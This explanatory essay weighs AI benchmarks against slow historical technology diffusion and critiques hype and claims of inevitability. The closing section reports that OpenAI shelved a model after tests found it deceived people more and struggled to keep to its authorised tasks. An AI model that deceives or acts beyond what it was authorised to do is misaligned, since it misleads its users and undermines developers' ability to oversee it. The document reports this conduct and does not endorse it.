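The ARC Prize Foundation also offers some evidence that a benchmark can predict effects. It says scores on its two earlier tests signalled the arrival of AI agents that write software, which then became successful products between late 2024 and late 2025. But this is one case, and the Foundation is assessing its own tests after the fact.

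The same paper explains why later scores on those tests may predict less. When the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model used the correct number code for the puzzles' colours, although the prompt had not mentioned it. The Foundation took this as a sign that the model had seen many such puzzles in training. A high score is then weaker evidence that the model will handle unfamiliar work well. Other tests become too easy to be informative. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors, reports that models score above 90% on popular benchmarks, which leaves little room to measure further progress.

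### The ceiling and the floor

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues at Google argue that most benchmarks measure a model's ceiling, the hardest things it can do, and hide its floor, what it can do every time. They wrote 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with four close variants of the same task.

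The researchers gave every question to each of 18 models six times. They then estimated how often each model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, for 16 correct answers out of 16. The top five models answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. The stricter measure also widened small gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure.

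Much useful work consists of many steps. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 20-step task without a mistake only about 54% of the time. A firm that looks at the 97% per-step accuracy may expect to automate the job and then find that it still needs someone to check everything.

The failure rate on ordinary questions is probably lower, because the test includes only questions that at least one model had failed. Errors also tend to fall on the same questions. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on single tries. Random errors at that rate would have given it about 70% on the stricter measure, but it scored 92.4%. A firm can often plan around mistakes that happen in predictable places. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers in this test, so a firm that processes text has less to worry about than one that inspects photographs.

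People aren't perfectly reliable either, and individuals correctly answered 90.8% of the questions they were given. Someone with that accuracy whose errors were random would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. Kelly and colleagues did not ask people to answer repeatedly, so the study can't show whether the best models are less reliable than humans over repeated attempts. It does show that models are becoming more reliable, since GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4% on the stricter measure and GPT-6.2 Astra scored nine points higher.

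### What an indicator must do to predict effects

An indicator is useful only if its readings depend on whether the effects are coming. Suppose, to use invented figures, that AI had a 90% chance of passing some puzzle test by now if it will transform the economy within 20 years, and a 60% chance if it won't. Passing the test then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so someone who gave the claim a 20% chance should raise it to about 27%. Many impressive results probably justify a similarly modest increase.

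An indicator is more useful if people know what mechanism connects it to the effect and at what level the effect should begin. Fermi knew both, but for AI, someone would have to work them out separately for each kind of job.

If an insurer handles 1,000 simple claims a day, a model that gets 97% of them right makes 30 mistakes. If nobody can tell which claims contain the mistakes, staff must still read all 1,000. At 99.9%, the model makes one mistake a day, and the insurer might decide to check only a sample. Most of the saving comes between those two accuracy levels, so a model could improve for years with almost no effect on the insurer's staff and then have a large one. The error rate on the insurer's own claims, with its own employees using the model, is a much better guide to that effect than the model's score on a public test with an expert's set-up.

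The indicator also needs a record of predicting effects, including cases where it stayed low and no effects followed. The ARC tests have at most the beginning of such a record, and solved mathematical problems have no record of predicting what happens in offices.

Even an indicator that met all these conditions might not predict when the effects will arrive, because large changes can take a long time to spread. Fermi's chain reaction worked in December 1942. The bomb followed in less than three years, but no reactor supplied electricity to a public grid until 1954.

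## The case that large effects come slowly

Nuclear power took 12 years to get from Fermi's chain reaction to supplying electricity to a public grid, which was quick compared with earlier technologies. Electric motors took about 40 years to bring a surge in factory productivity, and steam engines took about 80 to have their main effect, although engineers could show much earlier that both machines worked. Someone who expects AI to follow a similar path can accept that it solves famous mathematical problems and still expect most offices to change slowly.

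Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* and in a guide to it that they wrote five months later. They think AI's effects will be gradual even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly.

### From a capability to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the route from invention to effect into four stages. First, researchers develop a new method or capability. Second, companies build products that use it. Third, individuals learn to use the products and adjust their habits. Fourth, organisations and laws change to suit the technology, which often requires many people to agree. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, illustrates the first three stages with language models, a code editor that uses them, and people who make simple apps with AI.

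People can be slow to adopt a product even when it becomes available to everyone at once. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that "deployment is not diffusion". But they also report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to pick the model automatically. Slow adoption can therefore result from a badly designed menu as well as from habits that take years to change.

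Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI often speeds up a part of the work that wasn't the bottleneck. If drafting takes a fifth of the time on a project and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 82% as long as before. In law, firms compete so hard that faster work may only intensify the competition, with little benefit to society. Some institutions barely change. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious.

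Safety concerns slow adoption most where mistakes can do serious harm. The original essay describes a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators a good reason to demand long trials. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss a similar limit on products such as self-driving cars. Developers have to wait for real-world failures to learn from, and people may not want to be test subjects.

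Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's effects could be large, although some readers take the word "normal" to mean small ones. They compare AI to electricity, and in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with some of their critics, they say it could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, as machines took over most physical work after the industrial revolution. Automation on that scale could make AI transformative even in the strict sense, though only over a long period.

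Narayanan and Kapoor don't think the effects will be predictable either. AI companions surprised most observers, while the AI election manipulation that many people expected did not happen. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, now one of their critics, published a forecast of the years to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it eerily accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects.

Narayanan and Kapoor say news about capabilities shouldn't affect their argument much, because it is about what happens after a capability exists. They called it "strange" that many people became interested in their essay after being disappointed by GPT-5, and added that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view.

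### Why the first electric motors changed so little

Paul David's 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer* made factory electrification the standard example of a technology whose large effects came slowly. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, published in Faster, Please!, summarises the puzzle he was trying to explain: two decades after the invention of the light bulb, only 3% of homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines.

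Before electricity, a factory usually had one large steam engine or water wheel. It turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Devine (1983) describes the drawbacks in *From Shafts to Wires*, using engineers' reports from the period. Owners had to line up the machines in rows beside the shafts, even if this didn't suit the order of the work. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were running, and one breakdown could stop a whole room. Just turning the shafts took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

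The first owners to run a whole factory on electricity simply put a motor where the steam engine had been. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. The mill could use cheap power from a dam upriver, but its owners had not changed how anyone worked on the factory floor.

During the 1890s some factory owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. They could then switch off a department that had no work, and they typically used 20% to 25% less coal. But energy made up only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of a product, so even at the top of both ranges the owner saved 0.75% of total costs.

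The large gains came when owners put a separate motor on every machine and removed the shafts. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and move one without stopping the others. Cranes could carry materials through space that belts had filled, and workers had better light and cleaner air. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20% to 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. Those manufacturers had chosen to convert, so other factories might have gained less, but savings on coal could not have raised output that much.

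Even so, separate motors did not become the usual arrangement until after the First World War, and one shoe factory in Maine kept its shafts until 1962. Separate motors were expensive because each had to meet its own machine's peak demand, so together they often needed five to seven times the capacity of one shared motor. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines, and utilities had to build large power stations. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, blame the delay largely on old plants that still worked too well to be worth replacing.

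Devine's figures show that electric power raised productivity only a little before owners reorganised their factories. Between 1909 and 1919, the electric share of the power capacity driving American factory machines rose from about 25% to 53%, but output per hour of work rose only 12%. Over the next ten years the share rose to about 78%, and output per hour rose 72%.

David and Wright find that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups in the 1920s, which suggests a common cause. But they don't attribute all of the speedup to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had another strong reason to get more from each worker.

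### Steam, computers and the length of the delay

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimates that steam contributed very little to British productivity growth before 1830. Steam engines then made up only about 1.5% of the country's capital, and water power was still cheaper for many purposes because early engines burned so much coal. A job that took 30 pounds of coal before Watt took 12.5 pounds with his engine, 5 with the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century and 2 by the early twentieth.

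Steam was delayed for a different reason than electricity in factories. Many potential users of steam were waiting for a better engine, while factory owners in 1910 already had good motors but hadn't yet rebuilt their plants around them. AI's rapid improvement and falling cost should shorten the delay a great deal if AI is more like steam, but much less if it is more like electricity in factories.

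Computers provide a third case. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that people could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s.

| Technology | Starting point | Measurable effect | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam in Britain | Watt's patent, 1769 | Largest boost to productivity growth, after 1850 | 80 years |
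| Electricity in the United States | First sale of electric power, 1882 | Surge in factory productivity, from 1919 | 40 years |
| Computers in the United States | First commercial computers, 1951 | Faster productivity growth, from about 1995 | 45 years |

These figures depend heavily on the starting point. The delay for computers is only about 25 years if counted from the microprocessor in 1971, and the delay for steam is almost 140 years if counted from Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712. For AI, a 40-year delay would end in 2062 if counted from ChatGPT's release in 2022, but would have ended in the 1990s if counted from the first neural networks of the 1950s.

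Whether a technology seems slow to have a large effect also depends on which effect is measured. Crafts estimates that computing and communications technology already added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever added in Britain. On these figures, computers were already having a substantial effect when Solow made his remark, and Crafts suggests that the real puzzle is why people expected so much from them so soon.

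*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, goes beyond the famous cases to cover 15 technologies in 166 countries. It found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, but that newer technologies spread faster. The average supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, while the trend suggests that AI's delay could be shorter. Comin and Hobijn measured when countries began to use a technology, so neither finding includes the further delay before the technology's effects.

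### Why productivity may fall first

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why productivity statistics can look poor while firms are preparing to benefit from a new technology. Firms that adopt a technology such as AI also have to invest in training, new procedures and redesigned products. National accounts record the cost of this investment but leave out much of the value it creates.

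Suppose 100 employees produce goods worth $10 million a year. Their firm assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI, and output falls to $9 million. Measured productivity falls 10%, even though those ten people are building something valuable. Two years later they return to their usual jobs, and the firm's output rises to $11.5 million. Measured productivity is now 28% above its low point but only 15% above where it started. On a graph, the fall and the larger rise look like the letter J.

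Brynjolfsson and his co-authors applied this idea to computers. After allowing for unmeasured investment connected with hardware and software, they estimated that American productivity was 15.9% higher by the end of 2017 than the official figures showed.

The model is a good reason not to treat disappointing productivity figures as proof that a technology has failed. But a fall in productivity isn't evidence that a rise is coming, because the firm in the example would have had the same figures for the first two years if the redesign had been a waste of time.

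### The reply that AI spreads differently

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses human abilities. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the group argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focus too much on cautious institutions, and that the boldest users will set the pace.

In July 2025, for example, an update led Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to call itself "MechaHitler" and post graphic descriptions of rape. The company briefly took it down, but millions of people kept asking it factual questions afterward. Lawyers have submitted AI-written documents that cite nonexistent cases. According to one study the group cites, the share of legal professionals who used AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

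The group's explanation is that language models are unusually easy to adopt. To adopt a sepsis predictor, a hospital has to hold meetings, commit a large budget and train its staff, but a doctor can get a second opinion from ChatGPT just by typing a question, without the hospital's permission.

The two camps cite very different figures for how many doctors use chatbots in their work. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The surveys probably measured different habits or different groups of doctors, and neither figure shows whether patients benefited.

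Comparisons with how quickly people adopted earlier technologies can also mislead. The economist Alexander Bick and colleagues found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product. The internet had reached about 20% after two years, and the personal computer after three. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a PC was expensive while a chatbot can be free, and that most people used AI only occasionally. AI assisted with 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Even at the top of that range, if AI made those hours 25% more productive, total output per hour would rise by less than 0.9%.

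The AI Futures Project replies that hours of use are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. That is fair, but even fast adoption may not raise productivity quickly. In factories, motors supplied half the power before productivity surged. When a doctor checks an ordinary treatment plan with a chatbot, the work may improve a little while the hospital runs as it did before, much as when a mill owner attached a motor to the old shafts.

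The group's stronger argument is that AI, unlike a motor, could help with its own adoption. It expects AI companies to automate their own research first, because they have skilled staff and face little regulation. These systems could then help governments reduce bureaucracy and help manufacturers refit their factories. The group also doubts that learning from real-world experience must be slow. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars may have needed decades because they learned inefficiently.

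Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the system. They admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself. The history of electrification suggests that both sides have a point. Better engineering advice would have helped the factory owners of 1910, which is why utilities lent motors and engineers to customers. But advice would not have made it profitable to scrap a building that still worked. Owners of new factories had no old shafts to protect, and utilities found it easier to sell to them. New firms that start with AI may likewise change faster than established ones.

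### The diffusion gap

Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between when AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and when it does at least half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap will last less than three years and a 50% chance that it will last less than ten.

Alexander starts with the personal computer, which he says took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. He halves this because AI has so far spread faster by almost every measure. The gap could be much shorter if AI can do the work of the IT department a company would otherwise have to hire. Regulation could lengthen it, although he points out that it has delayed the self-driving taxi company Waymo by only about five years.

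Alexander's forecast is therefore closer to the slow view than the essays' titles suggest. His middle estimate for AGI is 2034, and adding ten years gives 2044, though this is only a rough guide, and the scenario he considers most likely is several years faster. He also sees a 50% chance that AI will outdo top human geniuses in 90% of fields within four years of reaching the 90% level. In most of the futures he imagines, superhuman AI exists before human-level AI has finished spreading through the economy.

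### Why delays protect false claims too

It is harder to use the next few years to decide who is right, because both sides expect them to look similar. In a joint statement in Asterisk in November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives. They define this as systems that can learn, adapt and work together at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything humans can do, but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that the world in early 2029 will probably look much as it did when they wrote, with people still doing most jobs.

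Their shared forecast also said that AI would still not be able to discover new science independently in early 2029. That already looks too cautious after OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. But this was a mistake about capability, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about what happens after AI becomes capable. An ordinary-looking economy in 2029 would fit both camps' expectations, so it would be almost no reason to prefer either view.

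When a claim allows for a long enough delay, an early lack of effects is only weak evidence against it. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a technology with huge effects has a 95% chance of showing none of them in its first ten years, while a useless technology is certain to show none. Ten years without effects then have a likelihood ratio of 0.95, so someone who began by giving the technology a 50% chance of having huge effects should lower that only to about 49%. This patience would have been right for electric motors, but the promoter of a machine that never worked could ask for it too. Electricity, steam and computers are famous partly because they succeeded, so we can't learn from them how often people wait for nothing.

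Narayanan and Kapoor make some claims that could fail sooner. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They also accept that their view will have failed if strong AGI is developed and widely used within a decade of the joint statement. But they allow that strong AGI could arrive more slowly, in which case their framework would still be useful. And if their prediction about persuasion failed, we would learn little about how quickly hospitals reorganise.

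A better test is to look at individual firms. Crocker could report large gains at individual plants in 1901, almost 20 years before national productivity surged. An advocate who blames AI's missing effects on slow reorganisation should likewise be able to find some firms that have reorganised and now produce much more than their competitors. If nobody could find such firms after many years of trying, the comparison with electricity would no longer be a good excuse.

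## The case that claims of inevitability and urgency distort public reasoning

Early claims about a technology can change budgets, laws and careers straight away, before anyone can check whether they are right. A company that reorganises around AI because its owners believed a forecast has spent the money even if the forecast turns out to be wrong. Hong (2026), in *Tech Hype is Cannibalizing the Future*, gives the example of a consultancy's estimate that AI will bring $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion in economic growth. Politicians can treat such a figure as objective evidence for large public commitments. Hong adds that predictions tend to matter most when people make them, and that most people have forgotten them by the time they can be checked.

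The money can go to waste. Several South Korean universities built virtual campuses in the "metaverse", a network of online worlds that promoters expected people to work and study in. According to Hong, many of them cost seven-figure sums to develop and attract only hundreds of users a day.

Critics who start from these consequences hold the fourth view of early claims, which is that talk of inevitability and urgency damages public decisions even when the technology works.

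### Hype as political action

*Deconstructing AI Hype* (Chowdhary, Zhang and Green, 2026) describes hype as a set of industry-led stories that present AI as transformative, inevitable and urgently necessary. Most critics object that these stories are inaccurate, and they recommend teaching people more about how AI works. The paper sets accuracy aside and examines the stories' effects. It argues that they lead to "AI entrenchment", in which power and resources collect in the AI industry, AI spreads rapidly through many sectors, and the public loses its say over where the technology goes.

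A technology can become entrenched even when the claims made for it are true. Suppose a city council signs a ten-year contract for an AI system because a salesperson says that every city will soon have one. The system may work as advertised, and other cities may well buy it too. But the claim of inevitability has still done harm if the council never asked whether residents wanted the system or how the city could leave the contract.

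The linguist Emily Bender finds the same mixture of research and promotion in the field's name. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) recounts that John McCarthy and three colleagues coined the term in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College. The term tied together several quite different research problems, appealed to the funder, and set the group apart from the rival field of cybernetics. The proposal also included a "conjecture" that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. Calling it a conjecture meant that the applicants didn't have to defend it. Early AI researchers also sought defence money by stressing the contest with the Soviet Union, according to Truthout's *AI Hype Is the Product and Everyone’s Buying It*.

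Bender argues that using the name "artificial intelligence" for protein-structure prediction, chess programs, face matching and chatbots still misleads people into thinking that one flexible machine does all of these things. The objection is weaker for today's language models, since a single model can translate, write software and work out the rules of unfamiliar games.

### Promises that nobody can check yet

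Hype is usually short-lived. Promoters make an opportunity seem about to close, investors hurry to commit, and disappointment follows if the product fails. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes a longer-lasting kind, "deep hype", whose promoters promise to transform civilisation at some undefined point in the future. Because nobody can test that promise now, attention and investment can continue for years.

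A vague promise is also easier to defend after it fails. Belsunces Gonçalves contrasts broad technologies with narrow ones such as insulin. A company whose insulin doesn't control blood sugar can't easily explain the failure away. A company that promises AGI can change the definition, find another use for what it has built, or say that the next version will succeed.

The most troubling claims combine a demand for action now with a promise that nobody can check until much later. A government told it must fund data centres this year to be ready for 2040 has to pay long before it can find out whether the advice was good.

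But some true claims take decades to check. A prediction in 1890 that electric motors would transform factories would have been one of them. The description fits some forecasters much better than others. Scott Alexander's forecast of AGI has dates, so his readers can lower their estimates as the years pass. It has become harder to treat AGI mainly as a fiction since AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, although neither result shows that AGI is close. A listener who suspects deep hype can ask the speaker what would count as failure, and by when.

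### Four meanings of "inevitable"

Calling a technology inevitable can combine true claims with false ones, as the supersonic airliner shows. Britain and France built one, Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003. But in 1973 the United States banned civilian supersonic flights over land, which ruled out many of the most useful routes, and nearly everyone kept travelling in slower planes. Someone who called supersonic travel inevitable in 1965 would have been right that it was possible and that somebody would build it, but wrong that no policy could change its future. They would also have been wrong to tell every airline to buy the planes at once.

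Each of these claims about AI needs different evidence:

| What "inevitable" means | What a speaker has to show |
|---|---|
| The technology is possible | A working system, or good reasons to think that no physical or engineering limit prevents one |
| Someone will build it | At least one capable group will keep the money, the skills and the desire to finish |
| No policy can change the outcome | Every law, treaty, tax and boycott that people might try would fail |
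| You must adopt it now | Waiting would cost this person or organisation more than adopting early |

Speakers often give evidence for one of these meanings and then assert another. Ten years after his 1983 prediction of a technological singularity, Vernor Vinge wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". That sentence goes from possibility to certainty. Vinge's reason was that the first people to build superintelligent machines would gain so much that nobody would hold back. He then argued that a law against such machines would only ensure that someone else got them first. This argument relies on the third meaning, which needs much more support because governments can also make agreements with each other and enforce them.

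Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued similarly in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Fisher and Severini quote him as saying that technological progress "follows an exponential curve" and that the future it brings is "unstoppable". Past exponential growth doesn't show that people are unable to stop it. Altman seems to have believed that policy could still make a difference, because in the same essay he proposed new taxes on companies and land to share the wealth that AI would create. A reader who remembers only "unstoppable" might not realise that he was also asking governments to make a choice.

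The fourth meaning is common in career advice. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told a conference that people would lose their jobs not to AI but "to someone who uses AI". Learning to use AI may be good advice for a programmer, but it doesn't follow that a care worker should do the same just because AI companies are certain to build better models. Nvidia also sells more chips if everyone acts on this advice.

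The reasons behind a claim of inevitability can also show how to stop the outcome. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argues in *The Coming Wave* that exponential technological growth will continue. Fisher and Severini find that he sometimes treats this growth as a property of technology itself and sometimes attributes it to demand, falling costs and the incentives of chief executives. If growth depends on incentives, a government can change it with taxes, subsidies or rules about who pays for harm.

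### How a belief can help to make itself true

People who believe that AGI is coming have a strong reason to build it before their rivals do. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Hendrix (2026), in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, describes a similar loop in finance, where the trillions invested in AI depend on hype and also create more of it.

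A simple model with invented figures shows how this works. Suppose the chance that a powerful AI arrives within ten years is 5% if no company spends heavily on it, and each company that spends heavily raises that chance by five percentage points. Five companies are deciding whether to spend $12 billion each. A company that doesn't spend will lose $100 billion if the AI arrives.

If nobody else is spending, staying out has an expected cost of 5% of $100 billion, or $5 billion, so a cautious company keeps its $12 billion. If the heads of two companies are convinced that the AI is coming and spend regardless, the chance rises to 15% and the expected cost of staying out rises to $15 billion. That is more than $12 billion, so a third company joins, which gives the fourth a stronger reason to join, and then the fifth. The chance has risen from 5% to 30%, although nobody has learned anything new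 about whether the AI will work.

Outsiders should therefore be careful about treating heavy investment as evidence. In this example, five companies are spending a total of $60 billion, but only two believed in the technology to begin with. The other three are spending because of their rivals, so an observer who treats the five investments as independent judgments is counting the same belief several times.

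*Towards a Socioeconomics of Hype* (2026), a study of a local AI industry, describes how arguments over what counted as hype helped to make people's work feel urgent and to justify exchanges of money.

However much funders believe in a technology, more spending doesn't help if it can't work, or can't work yet. Funders believed in AI in the 1950s and 1960s too, but Bender recounts that the United States cut its support sharply after a 1966 report, and Britain did the same after another in 1973. Both reports found plenty of enthusiasm but few results.

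A race can also end because one side decides to leave it. The United States began developing its own supersonic airliner in 1963, partly to avoid falling behind Britain and France. Congress voted to stop funding it in 1971, before a prototype had flown, even though the project's supporters could point to a foreign rival.

Critics can start the same kind of loop in the opposite direction. Widder and Hicks, in *Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate*, write that company leaders and investors sold generative AI to the public "as inevitable". But saying that a bubble is deflating is also a forecast, and investors who believe it have a reason to sell. Too few sold to deflate this one, and in March 2026 Hendrix was still describing investment in the trillions.

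### How people respond to outcomes they think are certain

The fourth view also includes the claim that people stop judging an outcome on its merits once they hear it is coming anyway. Psychologists have tested this with politics, university fees and traffic laws.

Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, surveyed 288 people in the week before the 2000 American presidential election. Each participant read one of five forecasts, which ranged from a clear win for Al Gore to a clear win for George W. Bush. The researchers attributed the forecast to a group of experts with an excellent record. Participants then rated how desirable each man's victory would be, from 1 to 9.

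Republicans rated a Gore presidency as more desirable after reading that he was likely to win, though they did not become his supporters. Democrats rated it as less desirable after reading that he was likely to lose. People who supported neither party showed no clear change, perhaps because they cared less about the result. The effect was modest. The published statistics imply that the forecast accounted for about 6% of the variation in ratings of Gore that other factors left unexplained, while party accounted for about 39%.

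An election forecast also shows how popular a candidate is, so people may have just followed the crowd. The second study avoided this problem. Kay and colleagues told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees put the chance of a change in tuition fees at 20%, 50% or 80%. Students minded a very large increase less when it seemed more likely, and valued a very large cut less when it seemed less likely. The stated probability had no such effect on their views of small changes. A separate group rated how likely the change seemed to them on a nine-point scale. Their average rating rose only from 4.3 to 6.0 as the official estimate went from 20% to 80%, so people evidently don't fully accept a stated probability, even from an authority.

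When people are certain that a restriction is coming, they can become more accepting of it, but they can also value the threatened freedom more. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) suspected that the response depends on whether people think the restriction can still be avoided. They told 76 students that lower speed limits in cities would make people safer. One group also read that the government would definitely lower the limits, and another read that it would do so if a majority of officials voted for the change, which was likely.

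The students who thought the change was certain were more favourable to it than those who had read nothing about a government decision (a standardised effect of 0.26). Those who thought it was only likely were less favourable (−0.18), though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both effects appeared only among students who drove often, for whom they were about 0.4 in each direction.

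A second experiment, with 258 American residents, found the same pattern for a ban on using a phone while driving. Participants valued phone use less if the ban was certain and more if it might still fail. Neither effect appeared when the ban was in India. This makes it less likely that participants had simply inferred from the government's decision that the ban was a good idea, since they could have done the same for India. In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*, Laurin explains that people are better off giving up if they can do nothing about a restriction, but have a reason to fight if they might beat it.

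These experiments were small, with about 25 or 30 people in each group, and they measured opinions immediately after people read a short text. Laurin's later paper, *Inaugurating Rationalization*, reports a similar effect in three field studies, of a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a smoking ban in Ontario and the start of Donald Trump's presidency. In all three, people rationalised the change more in the days after it took effect than in the days before, when they already knew it was coming.

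If the same holds for AI, an employer may do more to make staff accept a system by installing it than by spending a year telling them it is inevitable. A promoter who calls AI "almost inevitable" may even provoke resistance, because "almost" suggests that opponents could still win.

But AI, unlike a traffic law, isn't a single decision with a date, and many people want some uses of it and object to others. It is hard to find experiments that tell some participants that AI is inevitable, or that their country is racing a rival to build it, and then compare their views with those of other participants. The direct evidence for this part of the fourth view is therefore thin.

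Surveys give little sign that the public has given up on limiting AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found broad support for regulating AI across seven countries. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), which compares two waves of a survey, found that people became less accepting of AI while companies were promoting it heavily. Support for rules might have been even higher without talk of inevitability, but such talk clearly hasn't persuaded most people that rules are pointless.

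### Whether to teach people or to organise them

In *Making Sense of GenAI Amidst AI Hype and AI Personalization*, published in a journal for librarians, Morris (2026) argues that stories of a powerful, magical and inevitable technology make it harder for people to decide sensibly whether to use it. Her approach is roughly to teach people about AI, which is the obvious remedy if the main problem with hype is that people believe false things about the technology.

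Chowdhary and colleagues think literacy is the wrong response. They recommend "contestation", which means undermining the legitimacy of the people who spread hype and building enough collective power to choose a different path. AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* has a similar aim and recommends starting from harms that people already experience and helping them see how those harms are connected to the power of large technology companies.

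The case for contestation is strongest when people understand a technology but have no say in how others use it. A warehouse worker who knows exactly how a scheduling system works may still have to accept the shifts it assigns. A union might get those shifts changed, even if none of its members could explain the system.

But the two remedies are less opposed than they sound. Waging Nonviolence (2026) tells activists that AI marketing makes giving in "feel inevitable" and that their job is to insist things can change, but it also says that learning the details is essential to effective resistance. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* also found that people who knew more about AI were more likely to support regulating it. This correlation may exist because people who already wanted rules went on to read about AI, but it gives no reason to fear that education makes people passive.

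Organisers can't set accuracy aside for long. A union bargaining over AI needs to know whether a system can do its members' work. If the system can't, the union can argue that replacing staff will fail. If it can, that argument will prove wrong within a year or two, and the union would do better to ask for retraining, shorter hours or a share of the gains.

### Claims that serve the speaker and are also true

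A company that calls its product inevitable benefits if people believe it, so its statement is weak evidence for or against the claim. Judging the claim requires other evidence, such as tests by people who have no financial stake in the product.

Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt is a useful comparison because it was both a prediction and an attempt to persuade the American government to act. The physicists behind it feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. They were right that such a bomb was possible, and urgency was a reasonable response to what they knew.

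The American atomic bomb project began out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first. Germany never came close, and by the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found good evidence of this. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project around that time, but almost everyone else stayed. By then the project had its own factories, staff and momentum, and could continue without the fear that had started it.

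The letter's claims about the bomb and about the rival needed separate checks, and the claim about the rival needed checking again as the war went on. Dismissing the letter in 1939 as a bid for research money would have been a terrible mistake, but it would also have been wrong to still accept every part of it in 1945.

### The delays of late 2026

Two decisions by leading AI companies partly test the idea that nobody can slow AI down. OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but withdrew it in September, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in tests of alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers and users intend. The model reportedly deceived people more and had trouble keeping to its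 authorised tasks.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the delay.

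These decisions are clear evidence against the strongest claims of inevitability. Both companies face intense competition, so Vinge's argument implies that neither would hold back. Yet both chose to wait, which shows that each company could control when it released a particular model.

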